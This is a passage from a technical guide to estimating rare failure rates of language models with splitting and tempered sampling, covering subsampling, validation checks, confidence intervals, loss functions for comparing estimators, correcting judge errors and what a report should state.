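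van de Meent, Paige and Wood (2014), in *Tempering by Subsampling*, run Markov chains on subsamples of different sizes and let the chains exchange states. In simple trials, they found that independently chosen subsamples could make the chains reject nearly all exchanges, so each of their subsamples is part of the next larger one. They estimate that this reduces the computation for tempering by a factor of 2 to 10. Obermeyer, Glidden and Jonas (2014), in *Scaling Nonparametric Bayesian Inference via Subsample-Annealing*, add data gradually while sorting records into clusters. They prove that in one simple model the time needed grows in proportion to the number of records instead of its square.

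Averaging an instruction's score over fewer tasks makes it noisier but not flatter, because an average doesn't grow with the number of tasks the way a log-likelihood grows with the amount of data. The tester therefore still has to raise β. The inflation depends on β²σ², so the noise matters less when β is small, and the early levels can use fewer tasks.

In the example, about 64β² tasks keep the average weight within 5 percent of the correct value. At β = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, that is 23, 92, 207, 369 and 576 tasks. The average is 253, less than half as many as using 576 at every level. The error from the last step falls from 31 percent to about 10 percent, but the sampler takes ten times as many runs as it would with 25 tasks at every level.

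To keep the estimate unbiased, each particle can carry a random ordering of all the tasks, and each level uses the first few. The program then keeps the tasks it has already run and only adds new ones. It must run the model on the added tasks before it can reweight the particles, whereas it needs no new runs for reweighting when the score stays the same between levels.

### How much can subsampling save?

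Later theoretical results on subsampling in Bayesian statistics are discouraging. *No Free Lunch for Approximate MCMC* (Johndrow, Pillai and Smith, 2020) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a sampler that uses only part of the data at each step has at least one of three problems: it needs so many more steps that it saves little overall, its distribution is far from the right one, or its control variates must already contain nearly all the relevant information, leaving little reason to look at the rest of the data. For a common class of regression models, the paper proves that the total work still grows at least as fast as *n*/log *n*.

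*No Free Lunch for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a popular method that uses noisy gradients. Smaller subsamples make each step faster, but for typical datasets the loss of accuracy offsets the gain in speed.

The tenfold speed-up of Gunawan and colleagues is consistent with these results, which describe how computation grows with the dataset and allow constant-factor savings. Gunawan and colleagues also use very informative control variates, and Johndrow and colleagues add that the total must include the computation needed to construct such variates.

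Subsampling works better when the tester's score is an average than when it is a log-likelihood. A log-likelihood is *n* times an average, so *n* plays the role of β and grows with the dataset. Without control variates, the noise term β²σ² becomes *n*² times the variance of a single observation, divided by *m*. This is large even when the subsample is as large as the dataset, which is why Gunawan and colleagues need such accurate predictions. In the example with instructions, β stays at 3 however many tasks there are, so about 576 tasks are enough at the last level whether the full set has 10,000 or 10 million.

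## Checking a run and reporting the estimate

A sampler produces an estimate even if the program has a bug or the population never reached most of the failures. The tester should first check the sampler against a known answer, because only such checks can show that the program is correct. Checks on the sampler's own output mean little until the program has passed these.

### Checks against a known answer

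Direct sampling can check the sampler's estimate for a milder failure that is common enough to count. Suppose a real failure has a severity of at least 9, and about one prompt in 100 scores at least 6. The tester draws 10,000 random prompts and counts those that score at least 6, which estimates their rate with a relative error of about 10 percent. The sampler's estimate for the same threshold should agree. The prompts above the threshold should also be similar in both samples, for instance in their mix of topics.

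The comparison has to be precise, because small errors multiply from level to level. One of the faulty splitting programs of Bréhier and colleagues gave an estimate roughly 100 times too low for a very rare event, but only about two times too low for an event with a probability of 3.6 in 10,000. Their other faulty program returned half the true value for the rare event and was only 10 percent too low for the more common one. Detecting a 10 percent error at that probability takes about 1,000 observed failures, or nearly 3 million direct samples. Even if the estimates match precisely, there may be a problem that begins above the threshold the tester checked.

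A planted failure tests the whole path to a rare event. The tester picks a condition whose probability is known exactly and has the program count every prompt that meets it as a failure. For example, if a template has 50 equally likely values per slot, a particular combination of values in three slots occurs on average once in 125,000 prompts. The planted failure needs its own severity score, which should be about as informative as the real one. If single runs have a relative error of 20 percent, the average of 25 runs should fall within about 8 percent of the known rate. Planting two kinds of failure, chosen so that small changes to a prompt can't turn one kind into the other, also tests whether the runs keep both in the right proportions.

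This check can expose mistakes in the weights, the acceptance rule and the handling of ties. The planted failures don't use the real severity score, so the check can't show that this score leads away from the real failures.

### Checks on the runs themselves

The next check is the spread of estimates across independent runs, each with a fresh random starting population. The runs must share anything that defines the reference distribution, such as the random matrices that RARETRAP uses to build prompts. Physicists, who call their version of tempered SMC population annealing, use the variance of the log estimates to judge whether a population is large enough. *Population annealing* (Wang, Machta and Katzgraber, 2015) argues that this variance should shrink in proportion to 1/*N* once the population size *N* is large. If ten runs with 1,000 particles each give a variance of 0.5, runs with 2,000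 should give about 0.25. A large spread usually means that the runs explored different regions, as *Measuring glass entropies with population annealing* (2021) explains.

A small spread in estimates across runs doesn't rule out an error that all the runs share. Repeated GA-AMLS runs, for example, gave similar but wrong estimates because of a poorly fitted distribution. A shared judge, severity score or fixed subset of tasks can have the same effect.

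The number of surviving ancestors is available from a single run, whereas the spread requires several, as *Population Annealing Simulations of a Binary Hard Sphere Mixture* (2017) points out. A plain count can mislead when one family dominates, so Wang, Machta and Katzgraber compute an effective number of families,

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i f_i\ln f_i\right)$$

where *f*ᵢ is the share of the population that descends from starting particle *i*. If 33 families remain but one makes up 90 percent of the population, the effective number is only about 2. They require at least 100, with populations of 50,000 or more. A sampler with 1,000 particles and five levels that each keep a tenth can't meet that standard, because only about 33 families survive even with perfect moves. It would need at least 3,000 particles. When a single family is left, the results are most likely unreliable, according to *Frustrated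 Ising model on the honeycomb lattice* (2025).

The tester should repeat this check for every model and type of failure. In the simulations by Wang, Machta and Katzgraber, only 5 of 5,099 magnetic systems of one size needed more than the standard population, but 533 of 5,000 larger ones did. A high number of families also doesn't guarantee that the run has found failures. In the earlier example with harmless role-play prompts, the population could descend from 100 different ancestors and still contain none.

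Acceptance rates come next. A very low rate is a warning sign, but a good rate proves little, as GA-AMLS showed.

The last check is to double the number of particles and, separately, the number of moves. With fixed levels, the average estimate is the same for any population size, so the tester should compare the average logarithms, which rise when larger populations miss fewer failures. Small rises are hard to detect. If the log estimates have a variance of 0.5 with 1,000 particles, doubling the population should raise their average by about 0.125. With ten runs at each size, the rise would have to be about 0.55, or 70 percent on the ordinary scale, to be distinguishable from noise.

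### A failure type that no run has visited

All six checks can succeed while the sampler misses an entire type of failure. Suppose only one starting prompt in 100,000 can lead to that type through small changes. Ten runs with 1,000 particles each have a 9.5 percent chance of including such a prompt, and doubling the number of particles raises the chance to 18 percent. The runs will usually agree with each other before and after the doubling.

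Running the sampler again with a different severity score helps, because another score may lead the sampler to other failures. If the intervals from different scores don't overlap, the tester needs more runs, as Bréhier and colleagues concluded from their results. If red teamers have found a kind of failure that appears in none of the runs, the estimate leaves out at least that kind.

When runs find different types of failure, the combined failure rate is the average of their estimates, weighted by population size if the sizes differ. To describe the mix of failures, the tester also weights each run in proportion to its estimate. If one run finds only type A at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and an equally large run finds only type B at 9 in 100,000, the best guess is that 90 percent of failures are type B, even if both final populations contain equally many failures.

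### Intervals from repeated runs

With ten runs, the usual 95 percent interval is the average plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by √10. This interval works well if the estimates are roughly normal. Bréhier and colleagues prove that, for an idealized form of splitting with perfect resampling, the estimates become normal as the population grows.

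Estimates are often skewed in practice. *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants* (Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet, 2013) studies samplers in which the number of levels grows in proportion to the number of particles. As both increase, the logarithm of the estimate approaches a normal distribution, so the estimate itself has a long tail of high values.

Missing those high values makes an interval too narrow as well as too low. Suppose types A and B each account for half of the failure rate *p*. Every run finds type A and estimates its half with a relative error of 10 percent. Only one run in 20 finds type B, and its estimate is higher by 10*p*. The estimates average *p*, but 60 percent of ten-run sets include no run that finds type B. The interval from such a set extends from about 0.46*p* to 0.54*p*, which excludes the true rate. A nominal 95 percent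 interval from ten runs therefore contains the true rate only about 40 percent of the time. Resampling the ten estimates doesn't help when none of them reflects type B. The tester would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance that at least one finds type B.

The skew can be far more extreme. In the two-channel experiment by Bréhier and colleagues, one score measured closeness to the target valley. With that score and a true rate of around one in 10 billion, 100 of the 6 million runs contributed about nine tenths of the average. A set of 1,000 runs would have less than a 2 percent chance of including any of those 100.

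If the logarithms of the estimates look normal, the tester can calculate the interval on the log scale. For *m* runs whose log estimates have mean *a* and standard deviation *s*,

$$\ln p\approx a+\frac{s^2}{2},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{m}+\frac{s^4}{2(m-1)}}$$

With ten runs and *s* = 1, the 95 percent interval extends by a factor of about 2.4 in each direction. The formula fails if any run returns zero. Ten log estimates that look normally distributed also don't rule out a missing type B.

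### SCARCE's bound on overestimates

Wang and colleagues derive a bound for SCARCE that applies to a single run and covers all its levels at once. Write *p̂*ₗ for the estimated share of particles that reach threshold *l*, and *p*ₗ for the true share. *P̂*ₗ and *P*ₗ are the products of these shares up to that threshold. The bound assumes that, given everything that happened at earlier levels, the estimated share is on average no larger than the true one:

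$$\mathbb E[\hat p_l\mid\text{earlier levels}]\le p_l$$

Each new factor *p̂*ₗ/*p*ₗ then averages at most 1, so the ratio *P̂*ₗ/*P*ₗ starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such processes, gives

$$\Pr\left(\hat P_l\ge\frac{P_l}{\delta}\ \text{at some level }l\right)\le\delta$$

For δ = 0.05, the running estimate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times the true value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose.

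If the program sets each threshold so that a tenth of the particles survive, it always records a share of 0.1, so the assumption requires the true share above the threshold to be at least 0.1 every time. With 1,000 independent particles, the true share varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.0095, and it falls below 0.1 about half the time. Wang and colleagues concede that the bias at finite population sizes could go either way, but they consider the assumption satisfied in their experiments because the final estimates were close to the reference values. The violations are small for large populations, so the bound may be nearly right in practice, but the proof doesn't cover thresholds chosen this way. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, unbiasedness alone gives the same bound for the final estimate.

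Rearranged, the bound means that the true failure rate is probably more than a twentieth of the estimate. This is a lower limit, so it doesn't support Wang and colleagues' description of the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound". Even a run that misses every failure and returns zero satisfies the inequality, whatever the true rate is.

A safe upper limit on the failure rate has to come from random draws, such as the prompts each run starts from. Ten runs with 1,000 particles each start from 10,000 random prompts in total. If none of these prompts fails, the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, even if the rest of each run went wrong. If the sampler then estimates 1 in 100,000, the evidence that the rate is 30 times lower than this limit depends on the severity score and the moves.

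### Comparing estimators that return zero

Researchers who compare estimators on failures with known rates usually measure error in the logarithm of the rate, because rates span many orders of magnitude. The logarithm of a zero estimate is infinite, so Wu and Hilton transformed the estimates before scoring them. Fitting the transformation requires the true rates, which a tester wouldn't have.

The Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss of Parulekar and Liu is finite at zero without such a transformation. For a true rate *q* and an estimate *p̂*, the basic version is

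$$L=q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^{\hat p}\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every value between *q* and *p̂*, with more weight on values near zero. A higher α increases that weight and so penalizes underestimates more heavily. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same for rare and common failures.

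Overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost about the same at α = 1.5. With the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, the losses at a true rate of one in 100,000 are:

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| Zero | 3,400 | 30 million |

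At α = 2, one thousandfold underestimate adds as much loss as about 170 thousandfold overestimates. This is why GA-AMLS has lower average losses than QLD at α = 1.5 but much higher ones at α = 2. A few severe underestimates dominate the average. On the two-layer model, random hexadecimal input alone accounts for 93 percent of GA-AMLS's average loss across the eight input distributions. The two methods that search over text often return zero, and their average losses rise from 225–707 at α = 1.5 to 84,000–538,000 at α = 2.

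The symmetric setting, α = 1.5, is a poor choice for safety. When the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a loss of only about 30, half that of a thousandfold overestimate. This setting also favours low estimates when the true rate is uncertain. Suppose a tester thinks the rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The expected rate is about 5 in a million, but the tester minimises the expected loss by reporting one in 10 million. At α = 2, the best report is the expected rate. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α between 1.7 and 2.2 for overseeing the safety of a product.

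### When the judge makes mistakes

None of these checks detects errors in the judge that decides which responses are failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a judge flags every real failure but also one harmless response in 1,000. Among a million random responses, it flags about 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless responses. About 9 percent of the flagged responses are real failures, so the uncorrected estimate is about 11 times the true rate.

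Subtracting the expected false alarms requires a very precise measurement of the false alarm rate. The judge flags 0.11 percent of responses, so subtracting 0.1 percent leaves the correct 0.01 percent. If the tester had measured the false alarm rate as 0.105 percent, the result would be 0.005 percent, half the correct value.

Human review of a random sample works better. Let the judge flag *N*_f responses and leave *N*_u unflagged. Reviewers check *m*_f and *m*_u of them and find *k*_f and *k*_u real failures. The corrected rate is

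$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N_f+N_u}\left(N_f\,\frac{k_f}{m_f}+N_u\,\frac{k_u}{m_u}\right)$$

Failures among the flagged responses are easy to estimate. If reviewers check 200 of the 1,100 flagged responses and find 18 real failures, the estimate for all 1,100 is 99 failures, with a relative error of about 20 percent. Reviewers could also check all 1,100.

The unflagged responses are hard to check because there are 998,900 of them. If reviewers check 1,000 and find no failures, the judge could still have missed up to about 3,000, 30 times as many as it caught. To lower that limit to 100, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 and find no failures. Reviewers also make mistakes, and each failure they report in a sample of 1,000 unflagged responses adds about 999 to the estimated total, so a second person should confirm every one.

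A splitting run makes it more efficient to review the responses that came close to the judge's threshold. Suppose three thresholds keep 10, 10 and 11 percent of the particles, so the judge flags 0.11 percent of the reference distribution. The particles below the first threshold represent 90 percent of that distribution, those between the first and second 9 percent, and those between the second and third 0.89 percent. If reviewers check 300 nearly independent particles from each group and find no failures, up to 1 percent of each group could still be failures, or 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percent of the reference distribution. The review puts a tight limit on failures that the judge nearly flagged, but the limit for responses it scored as clearly harmless is still 90 times the true failure rate.

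### What a report should state

A reader can't interpret the estimate without knowing the choices behind it. Eshra and colleagues print the number of model runs and the full list of thresholds for each estimate, so a reader can notice a problem such as a repeated threshold. A complete report should state:

- the reference distribution, with enough detail for someone else to draw from it, and how it differs from actual use;
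- the model version, the decoding settings, the definition of a failure and which failure rate the estimate refers to;
- the severity score and, if the program computed it from a subsample, the size of that subsample and whether each particle kept its own;
- the number of particles, the levels and whether the program chose them during the run, the type and number of moves, and the acceptance rates;
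- the total number of model runs, including pilots, tuning, checks and abandoned runs;
- the estimate from every run, including zeros, and the method used to combine them and calculate the interval;
- the result of each check, and the lowest failure rate at which direct sampling confirmed the sampler;
- the upper limit from random draws alone, next to the sampler's estimate;
- how many flagged and unflagged responses people reviewed, how they chose them and how many real failures they found;
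- the types of failure that each run found, and any known types that no run found.
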